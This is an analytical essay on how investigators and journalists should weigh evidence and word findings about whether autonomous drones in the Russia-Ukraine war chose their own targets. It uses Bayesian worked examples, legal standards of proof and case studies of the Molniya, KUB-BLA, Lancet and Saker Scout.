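The case for machine selection starts from the objects at a petrol station, which include pumps, tanks, a shop, and cars that come and go. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous test drones at objects such as pumps or propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. The software may therefore have had more than one type of object to choose from. With no link to the drone, nobody could look at the forecourt during the flight. A lorry delivering propane might have pulled in after launch, and software trained to find propane tanks could well have selected it. Nobody would have decided to attack that lorry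 or its driver, just as nobody decides to attack the thirteenth truck that drives into the yard after the officer has counted twelve.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, states this view most strongly. "Machines are making decisions to strike," he told Kramer. He is well placed to know what flew over the city and whether it transmitted. But he overstates the machines' role in this strike, since by the Ukrainian account people had decided to hit the station. He may have meant the choice of tanks, or the Russian tests in general.

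The argument for calling the tanks an aim point is that a planner would map the petrol station as one installation, with its fixed tanks as part of it, much as a loading door is part of a warehouse. Kramer writes that a drone guided by AI can be more accurate than a munition programmed to hit coordinates. That accuracy alone would be a good reason to install the software, even if a person had already picked out the tanks on a satellite photograph.

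A rough calculation shows how much recognition software could improve the drone's accuracy. Suppose the drone has to hit within 2.5 metres of the middle of a tank, and its navigation errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction. The chance of a hit is then 1 − e^(−2.5²/(2×10²)), or about 3 percent. If recognition software corrects the last stretch and cuts the standard deviation to 1 metre, the chance rises to about 96 percent. A planner who wanted to hit those particular tanks would need something like this software.

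Finding tank-recognition code doesn't show that the software, rather than the planner, chose the tanks. If the model detected only propane tanks and the station had a single group of them, the software had one candidate, and selecting in the ordinary sense requires at least two.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, seems closer to this view. He called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training in virtual reality presumably means that developers generated pictures from three-dimensional models instead of collecting thousands of photographs. The "specific objects" could be propane tanks in general or the tanks at this one station. If the developers had modelled this station, the software was in effect finding a spot chosen in advance, which is close to fixed aim. An examiner with the drone's trained model could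 test this by running it on photographs of tanks at other stations.

Bondar's main statement fits either reading. She said the attack "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That statement is conditional and describes how the drone was equipped. Tom's Hardware paraphrased her as saying the drone was "using fully autonomous targeting" when it killed them, which is a claim about what the drone did.

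The facts Kramer reports fit the aim-point reading somewhat better. A person named a particular station, the target types officials mention are ordinary fixtures of a station, and nothing in the account suggests the drone could have gone elsewhere.

Two settings could reverse that judgement. One is the area the software was allowed to search. If it began searching a kilometre before the station, the drone could have dived on a tank in somebody's yard. The other is what the drone did if it found no tank. If it dived on preset coordinates at the station, the station was the target and the software only improved the aim. If it flew on across the city looking for tanks elsewhere, the software was choosing the target and the station was only where the search began. Officials who could read the code could presumably have read these settings too, if they were on the module.

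The list of target types matters for the same reason. A list of only fuel tanks and pumps would limit the software to petrol stations, but adding "car" or "person" would let it search the forecourt for vehicles or people. ČT24 writes that the software had learned to recognise fuel tanks or "benzinové pumpy", which in Czech can mean the pumps or whole petrol stations. This secondhand account probably draws on the mention of pumps in Kramer's report, but it shows how much can depend on one entry in a list that the public hasn't seen.

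Kramer's sources say that people chose the petrol station, but some outlets reported that the drone did. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) wrote on 25 August that, according to the Times, the drone used computer vision to "autonomously target and strike the gas station". OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, also describes the drone as selecting the station independently. That would be a clear case of machine selection if true, but both summaries rely on press reports of what Kramer's sources said.

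### Investigators from one side of the war

Everyone who collected the drones, read the files or listened for radio signals works for Ukraine, a party to the war, or depended on it for access. Ukraine wants foreign governments to send it more air defences and to stop Western chips from reaching Russia. A report that an autonomous Russian weapon contained an American computer helps it argue for both.

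Ukraine is unlikely to have invented the claim, however. Beskrestnov warned about these drones three days before the deaths, so nobody made up this type of drone to explain them. Officials also let foreign reporters photograph the modules. The accusation is slightly awkward for Kyiv, because Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his job as defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system of its own. According to Tom's Hardware, the tests were against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

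An accidental mix-up of debris is a bigger worry. Drones hit several petrol stations in the city that day, and Meduza reports that they came in waves. Debris from two drones could easily end up in one box, or a module from a dud could reach the laboratory labelled with the address of the fatal strike. Records of where and when each piece was picked up would show whether this happened, but the accounts don't describe any.

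Officials may also have expected to find autonomy when they read the code. Kramer writes that air-defence commanders first surmised it from the Nvidia modules and the missing antennas, and that further investigation then confirmed it. An examiner who expects a self-targeting drone may stop at a list of target types without checking whether the program ever used the list to steer. The officials may well have checked, but a reader can't tell from the phrase "revealed what types of targets".

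### Reactions and later strikes

In September 2026 the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern over "reports" that autonomous drones had killed three civilians, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026). His statement is a reaction to the claim and adds no evidence for it. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* gives the July figures from the UN's monitors in Ukraine as 27 killed and 280 wounded in Zaporizhzhia, but these totals cover all weapons and do not show how any one drone found its target.

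On 9 July a drone set fire to another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and wounding three (RegioNews, 2026). That death and the three on 6 July account for all four in Kharchenko's count, so the other strikes on the city's stations in those 24 days apparently killed nobody. On 3 August a drone attack on a Zaporizhzhia station wounded three people, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). Neither report says how the drones were guided.

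It isn't clear how many of these strikes involved the autonomous Molniya. Beskrestnov spoke of mass use in early July, Kramer's sources described an experimental system, and the Institute for the Study of War reported "limited deployment" in late August. A fire in gas tanks doesn't show whether the drone was autonomous. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026) reports that a drone set liquefied-gas tanks alight at a station in the city on 7 June. Ukraine says Russia had begun its autonomous tests there in May, so that drone may have been autonomous, but a human pilot who wanted a big fire would also aim for the tanks.

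The non-fatal strikes could be more informative than the fatal one, because many of those drones presumably reached their petrol stations. An analyst could map where each drone landed and compare those without antennas with the piloted ones.

The city's defences may have created a natural experiment on how the drones find their targets. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone flying to a tank's coordinates would hit the sheeting anyway, but a drone relying on recognition might miss the tank and hit a pump, a parked lorry or something else it had been trained to recognise. If drones without antennas kept striking other objects at stations with sheeted tanks, and the tanks at stations without sheeting, that would be good evidence that the software was influencing what they hit.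 The city has also put up some 240 miles of anti-drone netting, which physically stops drones, so the comparison would have to be between stations with similar nets.

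## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

Most of the evidence from Zaporizhzhia fits at least two of the three accounts of the strike. An investigator has to decide how much weight to give each item, and then write a finding that claims no more than the evidence supports.

Evidence favours one account over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that account. A burnt truck is equally likely under operator lock-on, machine selection and fixed aim, so it does not help decide between them. A missing receiver is strong evidence against operator lock-on but does little to distinguish machine selection from fixed aim.

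### An invented case

Suppose a small winged drone dives into a parked army lorry and its warhead fails to explode, so the airframe survives. Before opening it, the investigators look at earlier attacks by drones of this type. They estimate a 5 percent chance that the weapon chose the lorry, 70 percent that an operator locked on to it and 25 percent that somebody entered the lorry's position before launch. They then make four findings.

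In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the investigators' estimate of how likely the finding would be if that account were true. The percentage after the arrow is the probability they give the account after considering the finding.

| Finding | Machine selection (starts at 5%) | Operator lock-on (starts at 70%) | Fixed aim (starts at 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson-type module on board | 0.95 → 5.6% | 0.90 → 73.9% | 0.70 → 20.5% |
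| No control link on the intact airframe | 0.80 → 18.3% | 0.02 → 6.1% | 0.90 → 75.7% |
| Code joining recognition to attack | 0.90 → 65.6% | 0.80 → 19.3% | 0.05 → 15.1% |
| Log showing a lock by the software | 0.95 → 98.5% | 0.01 → 0.3% | 0.05 → 1.2% |

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Each step multiplies the probability of each account by the likelihood of the new finding under that account, then divides each product by their total so that the three probabilities add up to 100 percent. For the module, the products are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, which add up to 0.8525. The account that started at 5 percent therefore rises to 0.0475 / 0.8525, or 5.6 percent.

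So the module barely changes the probabilities, because most drones of this type would carry one whoever chose the target. The missing link has a much larger effect, mainly by raising the probability of fixed aim to about 76 percent. The investigators can now be fairly confident that nobody was flying the drone, but there is still an 82 percent chance that a person chose the lorry. It would therefore be a large mistake to conclude that the machine chose the target just because there was no pilot.

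On these figures, a drone built to hit preset coordinates would rarely contain the code, so finding it makes machine selection the leading explanation. The log then nearly settles the question. The log still has a small likelihood under the other explanations, because a developer may have mislabelled an entry, somebody may have forged it, or the software may have locked on to the lorry only to refine a position that a planner had entered.

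The least certain number is the 0.05 probability of finding the code under fixed aim. The probability would be much higher if every drone of the type runs the same program, including those that crews send to preset coordinates. At 0.40, machine selection is only 32 percent likely after the code is found, compared with 59 percent for fixed aim. The log would then raise the probability of machine selection to 91 percent. Investigators can improve the 0.05 estimate by examining drones of the same type that they know flew to preset coordinates.

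### Different starting figures

People also disagree about the starting figures. An analyst who has seen hundreds of piloted drones and no autonomous one may give machine selection a starting probability of 1 percent. Another, working in a city where wrecks without antennas have been found for weeks, may start at 20 percent. The table shows the probability of machine selection each would reach using the same four likelihoods.

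| Starting figures (machine selection, lock-on, fixed aim) | After the module | After the missing link | After the code | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 74%, 25% | 1.1% | 4% | 27% | 93% |
| 5%, 70%, 25% | 5.6% | 18% | 66% | 98.5% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 22% | 53% | 90% | 99.7% |

Without the log, the sceptic considers machine selection unlikely and the other analyst considers it nearly proven. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how common such attacks were beforehand, and they should argue about that. Once they include the log, they more or less agree.

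An investigator should therefore publish the starting figures, or at least say in words how common they took autonomous attacks to be. These numbers can be useful without being precise, mainly because estimating them makes the investigator consider how likely each finding would be under the accounts they don't favour.

### Counting the same fact twice

The multiplication works only if each likelihood takes the earlier findings into account. Suppose a radio monitor near the lorry also picked up no signal, and the investigators enter this as a fifth finding with the same figures as the missing link. But a drone with no transmitter is silent under all three accounts, so once the investigators know the link is missing, the silence adds almost nothing.

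They could make the same mistake with the code by counting a list of target types from the same program as a separate finding. If they count both the missing link and the code twice, the probability of machine selection reaches 98 percent without any log. They would be almost as confident as if they had a record of the lock, though they had learned practically nothing after finding the code.

Radio silence can still help check the search for a link. If the examiners might have overlooked a transmitter, an independent monitor that detected no signal makes that less likely. The likelihood assigned to the silence should then reflect only the chance of such an oversight. Witnesses and news reports can overlap in the same way. Five articles based on one interview count as one item of evidence, and two officials who read the same laboratory report probably count as one too.

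### What inquiries and courts require

Even with a probability in hand, an investigator needs a standard for how sure to be before publishing a finding. United Nations commissions of inquiry mostly use "reasonable grounds to believe" or "reasonable grounds to conclude", and the Ukraine commission that investigated the Kherson attacks uses the second. Roughly, the facts collected must be enough for an ordinarily careful person to conclude that the event happened as described, though other explanations may remain possible.

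Panels that monitor sanctions, such as the one for Libya, follow methods that a Security Council working group recommended in 2006. They are supposed to prefer verified documents and their own observations, and to look for several independent sources when they can't inspect something themselves. Readers can't tell whether the Libya Panel's sentence about drones "programmed to attack" met that standard.

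The International Criminal Court requires stronger proof as a case proceeds. Judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds to believe" it to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The court's lower judges refused to include genocide in the arrest warrant for Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir because genocidal intent wasn't the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. In 2010 the appeals judges held that this test was too demanding for a warrant, since it amounted to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

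In the invented case, a 66 percent probability that the weapon selected the target would probably give an inquiry reasonable grounds to believe that it did. A court could not treat this as proven beyond reasonable doubt, because there is a 15 percent probability that a planner entered the lorry's position, which is a reasonable alternative explanation. The log might meet that standard if the judges were satisfied that nobody had tampered with it. Courts don't attach percentages to these standards, so the comparison is rough.

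A prosecutor who charges an officer with attacking civilians has to prove what the officer did, knew and intended. The prosecutor may be able to do that without proving which of several objects the software picked, but an inquiry into autonomous weapons has to address that question.

### From "able to" to "did"

The scale below runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
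|---|---|
| "It carried a computer that could run recognition software" | An identified module, with a record that it came from this wreck |
| "It was able to select its own target" | A suitable sensor, a way of recognising targets, and working code that turns a detection into an attack |
| "It may have selected its own target" | Evidence of that ability, and nothing that rules machine selection out |
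| "It was set to select its own target" | The settings or mission file from this flight, or the account of someone who loaded them |
| "It probably selected its own target" | Evidence about this attack that makes machine selection likelier than the other two accounts together |
| "It selected its own target" | A record of the lock that agrees with an independent record, or evidence that excludes a choice by any person |

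Evidence other than a flight log can also support the finding in the last row. For example, a drone with no communications link might be set to search a road for trucks and hit one that drove onto the road after launch. If independent footage shows both the truck's arrival and the drone turning to follow it, a person is very unlikely to have chosen that truck.

"May have" needs the most care because it means little more than "able to", yet many readers take it as an accusation. An investigator can prevent this by naming the alternative in the same sentence, as in "it may have selected the lorry, or it may have flown to coordinates entered before launch". An investigator who writes "probably" should likewise include the account they think is second most likely.

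Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, show how to word a claim about ability. They list the automated features of many loitering munitions, note that outsiders do not know the orders under which crews operate them, and write that "we cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded". Before the New York Times report, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside a recovered Molniya, so it did not make even the claim in the first row.

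### The KUB-BLA

In March 2022, photographs of damaged KUB-BLAs appeared on Telegram and Twitter. The KUB-BLA is a small Russian loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a Kalashnikov subsidiary. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) connected the photographs with ZALA's advertised "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time", but said it was unclear whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine. It also quoted Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that when manufacturers call a weapon autonomous, they often mean that it steers itself to a target a person has identified.

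Some outlets dropped that caution. The headline of Neowin's *AI in warfare* called the drone autonomous. Futurism was more careful in *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?*, saying it may be nearly impossible to know whether the drones used AI to reach their targets. 19FortyFive reasoned that because Russia had used the KUB-BLA on people in Idlib, Syria, it was "proven in its ability to attack specific people", but any guided weapon can do that if an operator picks the person.

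*Autonomous Weapon Systems used in Ukraine*, a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, has the same gap between headline and text. The text says that the KUB-BLA would be functioning as an autonomous weapon in only one of its reported configurations, and that public information about these details is unclear. The headline would be accurate if "autonomous weapon system" meant any weapon with such a configuration, but most readers probably took it to mean that machines were choosing targets in Ukraine.

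In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Allen traced the claim to two press releases. One described a ZALA recognition system for industrial and agricultural customers and did not mention the KUB-BLA. According to the other, from 2019, the KUB-BLA gets its target coordinates either by hand or from a "payload targeting image". That phrase could refer to AI or to an operator picking a target on a video feed. An executive at Rostec, the state group that partly owns Kalashnikov, had called the KUB-BLA the Russian counterpart of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators pick targets on a video feed.

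The photographs were therefore good evidence that Russia had brought the drone to Ukraine, and the press releases were weak evidence of what it could do. Together they seemed to show that Russia had brought a drone to Ukraine that could choose its own targets, though neither showed this alone. The maker wanted the drone to sound clever, and headline writers had a reason to accept its claims, because a "killer robot" is more newsworthy than another small exploding drone.

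### The Lancet

The Lancet was a harder case because its maker, Kalashnikov, advertised it as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Allen took this claim seriously without assuming it was true.

In October 2023 a video showed a Lancet attacking what appeared to be a rocket launcher near Toretsk. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator holds the object inside a large square, a green border closes around it, the words "target acquired" appear, and the crosshair stays on the object until impact. This sequence closely matches operator lock-on. The EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* nevertheless refers to "automatic search" and reports that the crew now had only to program the drone and launch it.

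SOFX had a somewhat better argument. It reported that newer Lancets displayed the name of a vehicle type, where earlier ones had shown a general message that the target was locked. That suggests recognition software, which could help the drone choose a target but could also help it stay locked on one that a person had chosen. The Lancet apparently needed help staying locked, because an earlier version had shifted its lock from a vehicle to a pile of debris. A drone that shifts its lock this way is in a sense choosing what it hits, but only by losing the target that a person gave it.

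DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024) recounts how people hailed the Lancet's lock-on mode as potentially the first truly autonomous battlefield weapon, and how evidence of its failures cast doubt on it. Those failures matter less here than they seem to, because even a lock-on mode that worked perfectly would leave the operator choosing the target. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* lists image-processing parts and also reports that a ground operator controls the drone.

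People seem to make this error because terminal guidance looks autonomous on video, and the operator's choice came earlier, sometimes before the clip starts.

### The Saker Scout

The Ukrainian Saker Scout is a quadcopter that can carry three kilograms of explosives about 12 kilometres. In autumn 2023, The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone* relayed New Scientist's description of its deployment as the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", and added that there were no confirmed casualties. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, summarising a Forbes article, makes it clearer that the confirmation came from the drone's developers, who said it was striking Russian forces autonomously and could identify up to 64 types of military object.

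In this case, "confirmed" meant that the company had answered a question about its own product, although the word usually suggests an independent check. An examiner could check the 64 object types against a recovered drone.

DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* (2023) presents the deaths as fact in its headline, but its text calls them only "almost certain" and notes that official data were lacking. The inference is that Saker's drone attacks vehicles and vehicles have crews, so crews must have died. That requires at least one real attack in autonomous mode to have hit an occupied vehicle, and the article names none.

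### "Confirmed" and "guided entirely by AI"

The word "confirmed" reappeared in August 2026, after the report on the Zaporizhzhia strike. Kramer wrote that the air-defence commanders' suspicion of autonomy "was confirmed on further investigation", without saying who confirmed it. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* called the investigation "forensic". dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* called the strike one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, although Nvidia had confirmed only the component, not that the drone chose its own target.

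The Times headline's phrase "Guided entirely by AI" is defensible if "guided" means steered, since apparently nobody was flying the drone. But many readers will take it to mean that AI chose where the drone went, when people had sent it to a particular petrol station. International Business Times Australia wrote that operators had sent the drone towards the "general vicinity" of the station, which also understates their role and makes the machine appear to have decided more.

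Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) states full autonomy as fact in its headline but attributes the claim to experts in its text. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* includes "reportedly" in its headline, but its text explains that officials worked out the drone's "fully autonomous nature" when they found an Nvidia computer in the debris. In the invented case, that finding raised the probability of machine selection only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent.

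The OECD entry on the strike, which an AI system wrote, calls it "one of the first confirmed cases" of such lethal force. According to the entry, the database classifies the strike as an incident because a news article "explicitly states" that the drone made its own targeting decisions. Relying on the article's claim may be a sensible way to sort news. It becomes a problem when a researcher cites the entry as an international organisation's finding, despite the notice on the page that the information is not to be reported as the OECD's official view.

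The claim could have grown this much without any single outlet being careless. A headline writer drops a qualification that is in the article, the next outlet works mainly from the headline, and database editors then have to put the event into a category. Ukrainian officials have little reason to correct a version that is stronger than their own.

### Allen's analysis four years later

Allen concluded in 2022 that there was little reason to believe Russia was "yet" using AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Ukraine. He expected that to change if the war dragged on. He noted that many analysts saw the link to a remote pilot as the weak point of piloted drones, so he expected both sides to deploy more jammers and Russia to want drones that needed no link.

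Allen seems to have been right about the KUB-BLA, and nothing in the later reporting discussed here contradicts him. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described drones with machine learning as generally needing some communication with an operator, for example to identify the target. Kateryna Bondar, Allen's colleague at CSIS, took a similar view before 2026. According to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she wanted people to know that "killer robots" weren't deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet.

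By April 2026 Bondar had changed her assessment. Her report for CSIS concludes that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U. She cites Ukrainian examinations that found no parts for operator control. She also cites the drone's computer, which can run recognition software, and its behaviour in battle, which included selecting targets independently and coordinating by visual markings on the drones. The lack of operator-control parts fits the later V2Us better than the June 2025 version, which had a mobile modem.

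"Likely" is a fair word for this, though the support for it has to come mostly from the weapon's behaviour. In the invented case, finding a computer and no communications link still leaves fixed aim as the more probable explanation. Only someone who saw V2Us going after targets that no planner could have entered would have strong evidence against it. The introduction to the same report is less guarded, stating without "likely" that the war has revealed "the emergence of fully autonomous weapons systems".

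Allen's forecast about jamming has therefore held up well, but he did not foresee that jamming would also push both armies towards optical fibre, which keeps a person in control. Someone who applied his forecast in 2026 without allowing for fibre would overestimate how many radio-silent drones were choosing their own targets.

His argument that Kalashnikov would have boasted about AI targeting if the KUB-BLA had it has held up less well. It makes sense for a company trying to sell a drone abroad, but a developer who works only for the Russian army has little reason to advertise, and outsiders learned about the V2U from wrecks that Ukraine examined. He also expected sanctions to leave Russia short of the chips it would need, but the modules in Russian wrecks were consumer products that anyone can buy from a reseller for a few hundred dollars. He was only partly wrong, since he also pointed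 out that the Harpy had hunted radars since the late 1980s without modern AI.

The 2026 assessment isn't an independent test of the 2022 one. In May 2025, Allen introduced himself as director of the CSIS centre that later published Bondar's report (CSIS, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, transcript, 2025). The same group of analysts did, however, move from "probably not" to "likely" after new wrecks turned up.

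### Claims that say too little

Sceptics who know the KUB-BLA story didn't hold up can make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of proof of autonomy as proof of human control. GZERO's headline, "Humans still call the shots", covers every attack in the war, whereas Bondar herself said that killer robots weren't deployed. The test Kokhanovskyy described would contradict the headline but could be consistent with her statement, since one trial is not a deployment.

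In the invented case, the investigators start by estimating a 95 percent chance that a person chose the lorry. Finding only a crater would not change that estimate. They could reasonably say that a person probably chose the lorry, as long as they explained that they were relying on how such drones normally work, but they would have no finding about this attack.

Missing evidence counts for more when it would be expected to exist. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, had promoted swarm control since 2021, but Bondar notes that neither public sources nor the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS spoke to confirmed its use. Russia readily sends half-finished systems into battle, and soldiers facing a coordinated swarm would probably notice it, so her conclusion that Kronshtadt's swarms never got past the concept stage is strong. The same lack of confirmation would be much weaker evidence about a single drone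 with a software setting that nobody on the ground can see.

Official policy is weak evidence of what one unit did near Chasiv Yar, though people also cite it as though it showed practice. Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions Ukraine's official ban, its part in the UN talks and its support for resolutions on the human role in the use of force. All of this would be true whether or not the unit departed from that policy. A ban does make the attacks it forbids rarer if soldiers obey it, which is a reason to lower the starting figure. Kallenborn counts policies and public statements as useful clues, but only to the extent that states are open about them. Governments also have a reason to cite the rule, since it lets them answer a question about an attack without discussing the attack.

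Analysts may also dismiss the computer module. Nvidia told Gizmodo that its Jetson computers are "not designed for military purposes", which is true of the product but is not evidence about the drone. Because hobbyists use the same module, finding one barely changes the probability of machine selection in the invented case. But if the investigators had recovered the whole drone and found no such module, that probability would have fallen from 5 percent to 1.7, so looking for it was worthwhile. The module's drive may also hold the model, the code and the log. A team that considers the module meaningless may send it to a sanctions office to trace the serial number and never copy the files.

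The last way to claim too little is to count a person's choice of an area as the choice of a target. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* accepted that the Saker Scout's explosions were almost certainly killing soldiers without a direct human command, but called the point "somewhat spurious" because of what artillery shells do. Gunners also kill people they have never seen, but a shell can't pass over a tank and dive on a tractor, as a searching drone can.

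Counting the area as the target appeals to makers and armies because it puts a human decision into every attack. Sending a drone to one parked lorry and sending it to hunt across a whole district would then both count as human target selection. Investigators can keep these cases distinct by stating what the person chose, as specifically as the evidence allows, and then what was left for the software to choose. For example, they can write "The crew chose a four-kilometre stretch of road, and the drone chose the truck" instead of "The attack was under human control".
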